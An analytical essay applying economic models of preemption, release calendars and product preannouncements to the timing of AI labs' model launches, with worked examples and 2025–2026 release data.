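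In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, innovation slowed when products wore out faster, because customers would soon have to buy again anyway. Renting weakens the incentive to innovate even more, since the customer pays again every month. If companies released new products mainly to get customers to replace old ones, AI labs, which rent access to their models, should have long intervals between releases. Their short intervals probably have more to do with rivals, especially as many AI customers switch models within weeks.

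AI also has two of the conditions under which Goettler and Gordon found that competition speeds up innovation: many first-time customers and, at least for difficult work, buyers who care more about quality than price. But the comparison is loose, because the customers in their study buy a product and keep it.

Launching a model also costs less than launching a processor. Intel needed a working production line, and computer makers had to build the new chip into their machines. A lab needs time for testing and enough chips to run the model, but it can offer the model through a service that customers already use. Lower launch costs make small improvements worth releasing one at a time. This helps explain why Anthropic could release Opus 4.8 only six weeks after Opus 4.7, with a small gain in measured capability.

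Labs sometimes hold back finished models, as Anthropic did with the stronger internal model it had in September. In Borkovsky's model, a company might do this to discourage a rival, but that works only if the rival knows about the unreleased product. Anthropic gave competitors some of this information in December, when it published scores for unreleased models. But there is no evidence that it meant the scores as a threat, and cost or safety would be a simpler explanation for the delay.

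### Whether AI releases follow a calendar

If a lab followed a fixed calendar, a shorter gap would usually follow a late release, because the next release date would not move. Anthropic's Opus releases can be compared with a hypothetical calendar of one every 60 days, starting with Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025.

| Model | 60-day calendar | Actual launch | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 23 Jan 2026 | 5 Feb | 13 |
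| Opus 4.7 | 24 Mar | 16 Apr | 23 |
| Opus 4.8 | 23 May | 28 May | 5 |
| Opus 5 | 22 July | 24 July | 2 |
| Opus 5.5 | 20 Sept | 22 Sept | 2 |

Anthropic may plan Opus releases about every two months, but these dates cannot show that it does. They fit a 60-day calendar surprisingly well. Opus 4.7 was more than three weeks late, but the next release came only 42 days later, almost back on schedule. However, there are only five gaps, and they average 60.4 days, so a 60-day calendar was bound to fit the last date.

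Anthropic's and OpenAI's overall release patterns look much less regular. If either company has a calendar for all its models, the intervals are uneven.

Developer conferences set some release dates. OpenAI presented GPT-4 Turbo at its first developer conference in November 2023, and Anthropic presented Claude Opus 4 at its own in May 2025. A conference gives staff a deadline and guarantees an audience. But an annual conference can explain only one release date a year, and Anthropic launched eleven models in the year after Opus 4.5, not counting small ones.

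Anthropic kept releasing new Opus models at roughly the old pace after it added the Fable line, so the addition does not seem to have caused the trouble that the extra product caused Midas. Midas had to divide its developers between two products, while a lab can use much of the same training work for several models.

The alternation of major AI models and refinements can be compared to Intel's tick-tock cycle, with a new base model corresponding to a new manufacturing process and new post-training to a new chip design. The three Claude Sonnet models from 3.5 to 3.7 partly fit this pattern, since they improved while their pretraining loss hardly changed. But they included several refinements in a row, which is closer to Intel's later cycle with its added optimization step.

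OpenAI's releases fit Intel's tick-tock pattern less well. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than GPT-4o, so it would count as a tick. At Intel, each new design used the process that the previous chip had tested, so the equivalent next step for OpenAI would have been new post-training on GPT-4.5's base. But o3, released seven weeks after GPT-4.5, had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, so it was apparently not built on GPT-4.5.

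"Tick-tock" is a misleading name for how AI labs release models, in part because a lab cannot separate the risks as cleanly as Intel could. A lab can improve post-training on a base model it already knows, but a new base model has to go through post-training again before release, and the same methods may produce different behavior. Anthropic's base models also improved every month or two in 2026, which left little room to alternate regularly between the two kinds of improvement.

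### What a common calendar would do

A common calendar could slow an industry or maintain its pace, depending on what determines the dates. Intel tied its schedule to Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. This gave engineers a target and pressure to meet it. If AI labs instead chose dates that left enough time for outside testing, a lab that finished early would have to wait.

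But a release date is also a deadline. Suppose a lab starts work on each model when it releases the previous one, and a model takes 40, 60 or 80 days to finish with equal probability. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | Interval for each model, in days | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Release when ready | 40, 60, 80 | 60 |
| Release every 60 days; late models wait for the next date | 60, 60, 120 | 80 |
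| Release every 60 days, finished or not | 60, 60, 60 | 60 |
| Wait at least 60 days, with no deadline | 60, 60, 80 | 67 |

Under the third rule, the average interval is no longer than before, and one model in three is released with 20 days of work left undone. If testing comes last, the lab is most likely to cut testing. A minimum interval avoids this because it delays early models without rushing late ones. Neither a minimum interval nor a calendar would necessarily slow development, since the lab could keep improving its models while it waited and make each release a bigger step.

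Brown and Eisenhardt suggest that a company with a regular rhythm may set the pace for its whole industry. Rivals might then settle into a similar schedule without making an agreement that competition law might forbid. But Midas had dominated its market for a decade before the study, and Intel was far larger than AMD. Companies in such positions can probably withstand a competitor launching first. An AI lab whose lead may last only a few weeks takes a much bigger risk by waiting for a scheduled release date.

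## Launching before a rival

A lab may launch a model before it is at its best because it fears that a rival will launch first. Economists call launching earlier than would otherwise be best for this reason preemption. How early the lab launches depends on how much it gains from being first, how much it loses by rushing, and how much it knows about its rivals' plans.

### How the race uses up the prize

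Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied firms that each choose when to adopt a new technology. They showed that with two firms, the threat of preemption leaves both with the same payoff, because each moves its adoption date earlier to beat the other until going first is worth no more than going second.

Suppose two labs are working on similar models, and each would launch in week 20 if it had no rival. Launching second, in week 20, is worth 100. Launching first adds 32, but launching x weeks before week 20 reduces the value by 0.5x² because the model is less finished. The lab that launches first therefore gets 132 − 0.5x².

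| First launch | Cost of haste | Payoff to the first lab | Payoff to the second lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 20 | 0 | 132 | 100 |
| Week 18 | 2 | 130 | 100 |
| Week 16 | 8 | 124 | 100 |
| Week 14 | 18 | 114 | 100 |
| Week 12 | 32 | 100 | 100 |
| Week 10 | 50 | 82 | 100 |

If one lab plans to launch in week 20, the other can launch a day earlier and get almost 132. The first lab then does better by launching a day before that, and so on. This stops at week 12, where the loss from launching early equals the gain from launching first. One lab launches in week 12, the other in week 20, and each gets 100.

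If both labs launched in week 20 and shared the premium, each would get 116. But either could gain almost 16 more by launching a day early, so neither can rely on the other to wait.

With a premium of 8, the first launch moves only to week 16, because four weeks of haste cost 0.5 × 4² = 8. In this example the launch moves forward by √(2 × premium) weeks, so cutting the premium by three-quarters only halves the number of weeks. Doubling the cost of haste to x² would also reduce the haste, and a premium of 32 would then bring the launch forward by 5.7 weeks instead of eight.

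Fudenberg and Tirole also found that when the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt together at the late date that suits them best. In the example, this can happen if each lab has a finished model and can launch within hours of the other. A lab that launches a week early then still has to share the premium and gets 116 minus the cost of haste, so it does better to wait for week 20. A rival that can respond quickly may therefore make a lab more willing to wait, as long as the lab knows the rival is ready.

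The example has two firms, but AI has more, and Fudenberg and Tirole showed that payoffs need not be equal with more than two firms. The example also leaves out harm to outsiders, including any risk of catastrophe that all labs share.

### Racing against an unseen rival

Labs usually can't see how close a rival is to launching. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models scientists in the same position. In the model, working longer on a project improves it but raises the risk that someone else publishes first.

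The invented labs can face the same choice. Suppose a rival launches at random, at an average rate of r per week. If a lab x weeks short of its best launch date waits another week, it improves its model by about x points. It also runs a risk of r that a rival launches first, in which case it loses the 32 − 0.5x² points it would have gained by launching now. The lab should launch when the gain from waiting equals the expected loss, which happens when x = r × (32 − 0.5x²).

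| Average time until a rival launches | Weeks early, premium of 32 | Weeks early, premium of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 weeks | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| 2 weeks | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Close to zero | 8.0 | 4.0 |

When rivals launch more often, each lab hurries more, even if it knows nothing about their plans. The dates in the bottom row are the same as in the game where the labs watch each other. New entrants can therefore shorten an established lab's own intervals as well as the industry's average, provided the lab gains something from being ahead of them.

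### Customers move fast, but mostly to cheaper models

The six-week half-life that Cawley reported from Vercel's data implies a large premium on launching early if interest in a model of a given quality halves every six weeks whether or not the lab has launched it. In that case, a one-week delay loses 11% of the model's lifetime use, and a six-week delay loses half. If the decline starts only at launch, a delay moves the same use to a later date and loses little. The half-life does not show which case is closer to the truth. It also counts a customer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 as a loss for Opus 5, though Anthropic keeps the customer.

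A new model also need not be one of the best to win users. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to many labs' models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* reports that DeepSeek had under 1% of the gateway's traffic in April 2026 and was second only to Anthropic by July. DeepSeek's cheap V4 Flash handled nearly a fifth of all traffic that month, more than any other model. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (July 2026) notes that GLM 5.2, which has published weights like V4 Flash, was among the gateway's most used models two weeks after its release.

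Vercel measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and generate. The table shows the share that went to models with published weights. The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% |
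| August | 56% | 14% |

In August, closed models handled 44% of the tokens and accounted for 86% of the spending, so a token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much on average as one from an open model. The difference was greater among coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that in May, DeepSeek supplied 49% of these agents' tokens for 4% of the cost, while Anthropic supplied 28% for 70%. Customers paid Anthropic about 30 times as much per token as they paid DeepSeek.

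OpenRouter, a similar service, shows the same pattern. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026) counted a model as near the frontier if it scored within 10% of the week's best. From November 2025 to May 2026, about 84% of tokens went to models below that threshold. In one week of August, six models handled 80% of the traffic among the service's top models. They cost $0.50 per million tokens on average, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5, and scored about 77% as high as the best model.

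Both services attract customers who want to switch easily, and neither sees what customers buy directly from the labs, so their data probably exaggerate how fast the whole market moves and the share that goes to cheap models. Fable 5's sales are a better guide to what a leading model earns. According to spending data that Tunguz cites from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of its revenue a month after launch. That is low for a company's best model, but Anthropic had suspended it for almost three weeks of that month.

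Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, finds that among businesses in Ramp's data, 1% account for 80% of spending with OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with about $16 for the median company. A lab that launches first can therefore gain a lot of revenue from very few customers, who also have the most reason to test a new model immediately.

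Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that a model's earliest users tended to keep using it, while later arrivals often left. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, published by the investment firm a16z, explains this as a matter of fit: customers try one model after another on a task that none can do, and stop looking when one works. On this account, a lab gains a lasting advantage by being first to make a task possible, and would gain much less by launching a small improvement a few days before a rival. But early users may also differ from later ones in other ways, such as having built more software around the model, so the pattern does not prove that being first caused their loyalty.

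### Prices, staff and investors

A lab can charge more while no rival offers the same capability. A July post by Tunguz (2026) estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls roughly tenfold a year. If the decline is steady, the price falls about 23% during a six-week launch delay.

The fall can be faster when a strong competitor arrives. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 forty days after Anthropic launched Opus 5. Its public version scored 61 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Opus 5 at one of Opus 5's settings. According to *模型发布当天就过时*, an article from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, Muse Spark cost $0.55 per task and Opus 5 cost $1.23.

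Leading models may also help a lab to recruit and keep researchers, but the evidence is thin. According to the newsletter AI Daily Pulse (2026), Google confirmed on 24 June that Gemini 3.5 Pro would miss its promised June release. In the same week, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic. The newsletter attributes a $269 billion fall in the value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, to the two departures. But the delay became public that week too, so the fall can't be attributed to either event, and the timing doesn't show that a late model made anyone leave.

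Investors may matter most just before a lab sells shares. IT之家 links the fast pace of Anthropic and OpenAI to their plans to go public, at a time when private investors valued each at nearly $1 trillion. At that valuation, a 1% change in share price is worth about $10 billion. A lab might therefore want to lead the rankings during the weeks of its share offering, even if it expects to lose the lead soon after. But a serious failure in those weeks would be just as visible, which gives the lab a reason to be careful.

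The evidence suggests that a lab gains a good deal from being the first to make a difficult task possible for its largest customers. Being first with a minor update is probably worth much less, yet labs also launch minor updates very close together.

### Launches that come in clusters

Two periods stand out. The dates for 2025 come from the labs' announcements.

| November to December 2025 | First week of September 2026 |
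|---|---|
| 12 Nov: GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 1 Sept: Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
| 17 Nov: Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 2 Sept: Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) |
| 18 Nov: Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 2 Sept: Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) |
| 24 Nov: Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 3 Sept: GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| 1 Dec: DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | |
| 11 Dec: GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | |

In a smaller coincidence, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also became available on the same Thursday, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*.

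The simple preemption game does not explain such clusters, because in the example one lab launches in week 12 and the other waits until week 20. Competition could still produce clusters if labs hold finished models and release them as soon as a rival launches, or if several labs learn of the same planned launch and all try to beat it.

Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that the September launches were "not a coincidence", according to IT之家. Noah Faro, the technology head of an AI finance start-up, agreed and described how labs could learn of each other's plans. People in the industry talk, and labs rent computing power from the same few suppliers, so a change in what is available can reveal that a rival is preparing something.

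A few launches do look like responses to a rival. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and drew worldwide attention. Alibaba launched Qwen 2.5-Max on 28 January, according to the release calendar in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). That was the eve of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday, so Alibaba probably chose the date with a rival in mind.

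OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is a more disputed case. After Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, according to press reports of an internal memo. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 97 days after GPT-5. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing.

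In September 2026, Meta's model overtook Google's on Artificial Analysis' index within about five hours, which 钛媒体 presents as a sign that models go out of date on the day they launch. But neither model led the index, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 66 points, so the five hours do not measure how long a leading model stays ahead. Both labs were already releasing small updates at short intervals: Google had launched its previous Flash model three weeks before, and Meta its previous Spark model about a month before.

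### Other reasons for the same dates

Altman told CNBC that September had a simpler explanation, which was that everyone had come back from the summer holidays. Anthropic had indeed gone 39 days without a launch, longer than usual for that summer, but Google and Meta both launched models in August, and none of the four labs had released a flagship in the first week of September 2025. Holidays fit the 2025 cluster better, since three of its six launches came in the ten days before Thanksgiving and December 2024 had also been busy.

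Conferences can also cause launches to cluster. Amazon launched its Nova models at re:Invent, its yearly conference for cloud customers, and Google often holds announcements for its conference in May. Neither event explains the September cluster.

Shared hardware could produce clusters of releases even if labs weren't racing. If several labs receive a new generation of chips in the same months and train for about as long, their models will be ready at about the same time. This is a poor explanation for much of the September cluster, because Faro described most of that week's releases from Anthropic, Meta and Google as updates of existing models, unlike Astra. An update can still depend on chips, but it doesn't need to wait for a new generation.

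Government decisions may also lead rival labs to launch at about the same time. Platformer wrote in July 2026 that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. If officials clear two labs' models in the same week, both labs may launch then, whatever they had planned.

Labs are also more likely to launch in the same week by coincidence than it seems. If seven labs each launched independently about once every eight weeks, the average Segreto measured up to mid-July 2026, four or more would launch in the same week about once every three years. If each launched every four weeks, this would happen about once every 14 weeks. By September, Anthropic was launching about every four weeks and several rivals were close to that rate, so chance alone could plausibly have produced the cluster.

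The 2025 cluster is harder to dismiss as chance. Segreto's average of one major release every 14 days implies about two every 30 days, while the table lists six. If launches came at random at that rate, a given 30-day period would have six or more only about 2% of the time. But the busiest month of any year will look unusual, so the chance of seeing such a cluster at some point in the year is higher than 2%.

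Different records would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Labs react to each other | Planned dates move within days of news about a rival |
| Shared hardware | Training runs end together, and the time from training to launch is normal |
| Holidays and conferences | The same weeks are busy every year |
| Government decisions | Launches follow soon after clearance |
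| Chance | Clusters are no more common than independent launches would produce |

Public release dates are enough to check whether yearly patterns or chance could explain why launches cluster. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) lists 47 major releases, dated by each lab's own announcement where possible. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* separately lists 36 releases from companies outside the five labs it treats as the frontier. These smaller developers could serve as a comparison group. If they launch in the same weeks as the frontier labs, holidays or hardware become more likely causes, since most of them have little chance of releasing a comparable model before OpenAI or Google.

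Researchers would need the labs' internal schedules to detect a reaction to rivals, especially the launch dates each lab had planned before and after a rival's launch. An accident that delayed only one lab would be even more useful, because it would change the competition without changing the other labs' chip supplies or holiday schedules. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 seems to be an imperfect test of this kind, because government decisions were affecting OpenAI's next release at about the same time.

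### What haste costs in science

If competition does make labs launch early, it also matters how much worse the rushed products are. Hill and Stein's study of structural biology gives unusually good evidence on this, because scientists who work out a protein's shape deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores its quality objectively. One measure is how fine a detail the experimental data can resolve.

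Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each of about 20,000 structures would attract, using facts that scientists knew before starting work, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Scientists working on high-potential proteins were about 60% more likely to be racing another team than those working on low-potential proteins (roughly 10% against 6%). They finished about two and a half months sooner, on work that otherwise took about 1.8 years. Their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the average low-potential structure was better than about three-quarters of the high-potential ones.

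Hill and Stein checked whether the quality gap arises because important proteins are harder to work with. Accounting for each protein's size reduced the gap only from 0.67 to 0.61 standard deviations. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap was still about 0.5, so careless scientists choosing important proteins cannot entirely explain it. The difference in speed, however, was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

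Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose mission is to map many kinds of protein. These groups have less to gain from being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in journals, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The quality of their structures fell less as potential rose. In a separate survey experiment, they randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who thought they had more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

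Other teams later redid many of the rushed structures and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. But this was more expensive than if the first team had taken longer, because an improvement usually required a new experiment, which cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions.

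The scientists rushed even though finishing second was still fairly well rewarded. Hill and Stein (2023) found in an earlier study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though the winners received more attention. A premium for finishing first can therefore reduce quality even when it is far from winner-take-all.

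An AI lab can also fix a rushed model, and doing so costs less than repeating a biology experiment. The comparison does not hold for harm done before the fix, because a later update cannot undo a cyberattack and a lab cannot recall published weights.

### Shorter tests and late safety documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, rather than the months they once had. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one of them said that testing revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI launched later in April 2025. People familiar with the tests blamed competition for the shorter testing periods.

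OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The newspaper also reported criticism that OpenAI ran some tests on earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said those versions were basically identical to the final one. METR noted that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time before launch.

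A lab that automates half of its tests can do the same work in fewer days, so less time does not always mean weaker testing. But automation helps most with dangers that testers already know how to look for, and the account of GPT-4 suggests that some dangers take weeks of exploration to find.

Several labs also published safety documents late or not at all. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a document describing the model's abilities and test results, about three weeks later. Google said the launch was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company was deliberately launching faster to keep up with the industry.

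OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and said the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card in August. Soon after the launch, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not yet public.

When a lab publishes its test results late, customers and outside researchers start using the model before they can check what the lab found. If the next model arrives within two months, a delay of three to six weeks takes up much of the time in which the results are useful. A delay does not prove that the lab skipped tests, since staff may have written up the results afterwards.

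Labs took some precautions in the September 2026 launches, even if they were also racing to be first. Tauschek and Wong (2026), in *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched models in the same week with tighter controls on advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had delayed its model, Astra, for extra safety tests, and it was the company's first model rated critical for cybersecurity. It still came out within two days of three rivals' models. Without OpenAI's original schedule, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests ended because the testers were satisfied or because the company felt it could wait no longer.

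## Announcing and previewing models before release

A lab can tell customers and rivals about a model before it is ready to launch it. Economists use the term "preannouncement" for a public statement about a product that customers can't yet use. A preview gives selected users early access to the product. A leak is information that the company did not officially publish, and a forecast is an estimate that doesn't commit the company to anything. Google's promise to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 was a preannouncement, while an analyst's estimate of the same month based on Google's past launches would have been a forecast.

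### Why news of a product makes buyers wait

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied goods, such as telephones, that are worth more to each user when more people use compatible ones. The people who already use a product, its installed base, attract new users, which can keep out a better product. But if buyers hear about the better product early enough, some will wait for it, and the installed base stops growing.

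Suppose one buyer arrives each month and values a product at its quality plus one point for every person already using it. The existing product has a quality of 10, and a new one with a quality of 13 will arrive in month 5. If nobody knows it is coming, the first four buyers choose the existing product. The fifth gets 10 + 4 = 14 points from the existing product and 13 from the new one, so nobody ever buys the new one.

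Suppose instead that the news comes out after two purchases, and each month of waiting takes away a quarter of a point. The third buyer gets 10 + 2 = 12 points by buying the old product now, or 13 − 0.5 = 12.5 by waiting until month 5, and so waits. The fourth buyer also waits. In month 5 the new product is worth 13 points and the old one 12, and the gap grows with each sale.

The first two buyers are left with a product that nobody else will adopt. Farrell and Saloner call such buyers "stranded", and they conclude that early announcements may help or harm society overall. An established company can also announce an upgrade to hurt a newcomer's sales, since customers who wait for the upgrade don't buy the newcomer's product.

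### DVD and DIVX

The first DVD players went on sale in the United States in early 1997. On 8 September that year Circuit City, the country's leading electronics retailer, announced a competing format called DIVX, in which customers would pay $4 to $5 to watch a disc for 48 hours. DIVX players could play DVDs, but DVD players could not play DIVX discs. Circuit City gave no firm launch date, and DIVX launched nationally just over a year later.

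Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, tested whether the announcement made people put off buying DVD players. They estimated how monthly sales from manufacturers to retailers between April 1997 and June 2000 depended on price, season, film studios' support and the number of popular films on DVD. Sales from September to December 1997 were about 20% lower than expected from those factors.

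This is weak evidence, because a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in seven if the announcement had no effect. The estimate also relies on a single event lasting four months, so anything else that held back sales that autumn would look like an effect of DIVX. But weekly sales to retailers point the same way. They fell through the last quarter of 1997, when Christmas should have raised them, and mostly rose through the last quarter of 1998.

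Circuit City gained little from the delay. DVD sales recovered, and the company gave up on DIVX in June 1999 after investing more than $207 million. By then at most 165,000 DIVX players had sold, compared with at least 1.9 million DVD players. Dranove and Gandal could not tell whether Circuit City had meant to stall DVD or had expected to launch sooner.

### Late and false promises

Software companies have often missed the release dates they announced. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) found that nearly half of 123 software products announced between 1985 and 1995 came out more than three months late. Some people in the industry use "vaporware" for any product that arrives very late or never, while others reserve the word for deliberate deception. A late product doesn't prove deception, because engineers can be too optimistic.

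Levy's *Vaporware* models a market in which customers don't know when a company's upgrade will be ready. A company that will have it early tells the truth, but one that will have it later makes false claims and, if customers believe them, takes sales from its competitor.

A false announcement may also be aimed at a competitor. Ofek and Turut, in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, model an established company and a possible entrant that are both unsure whether a new product will sell. The established company may falsely announce a product to keep the entrant out. This could instead encourage the entrant, which may take the announcement as a sign that a well-informed company thinks the market is worth having.

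A company can announce a product at almost no cost, so customers need a reason to believe the announcement, such as the company's reputation or supporting evidence. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) finds that when a company cares about its reputation, customers can learn something about a product's quality even from a costless announcement. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) finds that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, while investors ignored announcements that a company could easily take back.

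Reputation should matter more for AI labs than it did for software companies in the 1990s, because a lab that launches every month soon needs customers to believe its next announcement. But concern for reputation cannot prevent honest mistakes about how long a model will take.

### How an announcement can move the launch date

An announcement lengthens the interval between releases if it keeps customers from leaving while the lab takes more time. Suppose a lab's model has fallen behind, and 3% of its customers leave each week. After six weeks, 83% remain. If a believable announcement cuts the weekly loss to 1%, the lab can take eighteen weeks to release its next model and still have 83%.

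Announcing a model before release works best at keeping customers when the lab gives no exact date, customers find it hard to leave and come back, and no rival has a comparable model nearly ready. It only works for a short time, because if the model keeps failing to appear, customers stop believing in it and the number leaving each week rises again.

Announcing an exact date can have the opposite effect, because the lab may cut its testing short to meet it. Missing the date can be expensive. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) found that among 101 companies that missed deadlines for new products, news of the delay cut a company's market value by 5.25% on average. A lab about to sell shares would have an especially strong reason to launch on time, even if the model wasn't finished.

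An announced date also gives rivals something to beat. In the earlier example of two labs, launching second is worth 100 points, and launching first in week 15 is worth 132 − 0.5 × 5² = 119.5. If one lab announces a launch in week 16, a rival that could be ready in week 15 gains 19.5 points by going first. An announcement is therefore most likely to bring launches forward when the date is exact, being first is valuable and a rival is close behind. If the nearest rival is six months from being ready, it can do little to beat the date.

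### Gemini 4 Carbon's lead

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, in a post by its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), titled *Gemini 4 Carbon*. At first only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it, but Google promised a wider release "as soon as possible", after it had collected feedback and improved the safeguards. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that the model immediately took first place on Artificial Analysis' index with 59 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. The index had moved to harder tests, so these scores can't be compared with those from early September.

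Google gave paying developers, businesses and AI Ultra subscribers access to Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 the day before, which took first place with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Carbon had led for twelve days, but ordinary customers couldn't use it during that time.

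A preview can give a lab a public lead without a general release. Google highlighted Gemini 4 Carbon's ranking in its announcement, according to *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It* (Park, 2026). The score was better evidence than a promise because an outside firm had tested the model. But the score didn't show when customers would get Carbon or how the new safeguards would affect the model.

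Labs also use "preview" in product names, so the word doesn't always indicate who can use a model. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* describes how a model with that label led an earlier version of the ranking in February 2026, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing leads therefore requires checking who had access at the time.

Anthropic may have timed Fable 5.2 to come out before Google's Carbon was widely available. It probably had some choice of date, since it had post-trained the model alongside Opus 5.5. Google had not said when Carbon's wider release would be, but its previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, was released widely 13 days after it was announced. The same schedule would have put Carbon's wider release on 10 November. Anthropic also cut its price per token by 20% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2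 and Mythos 5.2*). This doesn't prove that Anthropic was reacting to Google, and the launch may just have been ready that week.

### Previews and the release interval

| Model | Announcement | Wider release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 20 Dec 2024 | 16 Apr 2025 | 117 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 Sept 2026 | 13 Oct 2026 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 28 Oct 2026 | 10 Nov 2026 | 13 |

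Google announced Argon and Carbon 28 days apart and released them 28 days apart. If every model spends 13 days in preview, each one reaches the public 13 days later than it could have, but the interval between releases stays the same. Previews lengthen the interval only if each one is longer than the last, or if the lab doesn't work on its next model during the preview.

Anthropic's Mythos models began with a preview and then moved to permanently restricted access. Partners had Claude Mythos Preview about two months before the public got Fable 5. This let Anthropic show what its best model could do without selling it to everyone. By November, public and restricted access began on the same day, with Anthropic launching Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together and describing them as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while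 organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

Under this arrangement, the lab doesn't have to hold back the whole model until every ability is safe to offer to everyone, which may shorten the wait for the public. But general release still depends on the safeguards being ready, as it did for Carbon.

Executives' hints contain much less information than previews. When Google announced Carbon, Varun Mohan, who runs its coding platform Antigravity, wrote on X that people had enjoyed using the model internally. He said it would come to Antigravity after more of the selected defenders had received it, but gave no date. The hint proved accurate within two weeks. But customers could not have planned much around the post, and Mohan would have had no date to retract if Google had changed its plans.

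### Whether AI customers wait

Announcing Carbon before its release gives a customer who pays by use little reason to stop buying from Anthropic in the meantime, because they can use Opus 5.5 until Carbon comes out and try Carbon that day. Someone buying a DVD player in 1997 had more reason to wait, because they expected to keep it for years and choosing the wrong format would have been costly.

Low switching costs also give Google's own customers little reason to stay. Suppose a rival's model is worth an extra $1,000 a week to a customer, and their current lab promises to match it soon. If each switch costs $500 in staff time, leaving and coming back costs $1,000, so the customer stays only if the wait is shorter than a week. If each switch costs $6,000, the customer would stay for a wait of up to twelve weeks. Low switching costs therefore make announcements less useful both for stalling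 rivals and for giving a lab more time before release.

Some customers have reasons to wait. A company that has tuned its software to one model may put off moving to another if a better one is two weeks away. A company about to sign a yearly contract has more to lose from choosing badly. Compatibility matters less than it did for video discs, since customers don't usually need their neighbors to use the same model. Shared tools and instructions written for one model still give customers some reason to use the same one.

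Temporary discounts give customers a reason to try a model at launch rather than wait. Google launched Carbon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and said both prices would double three weeks later, on 1 December.

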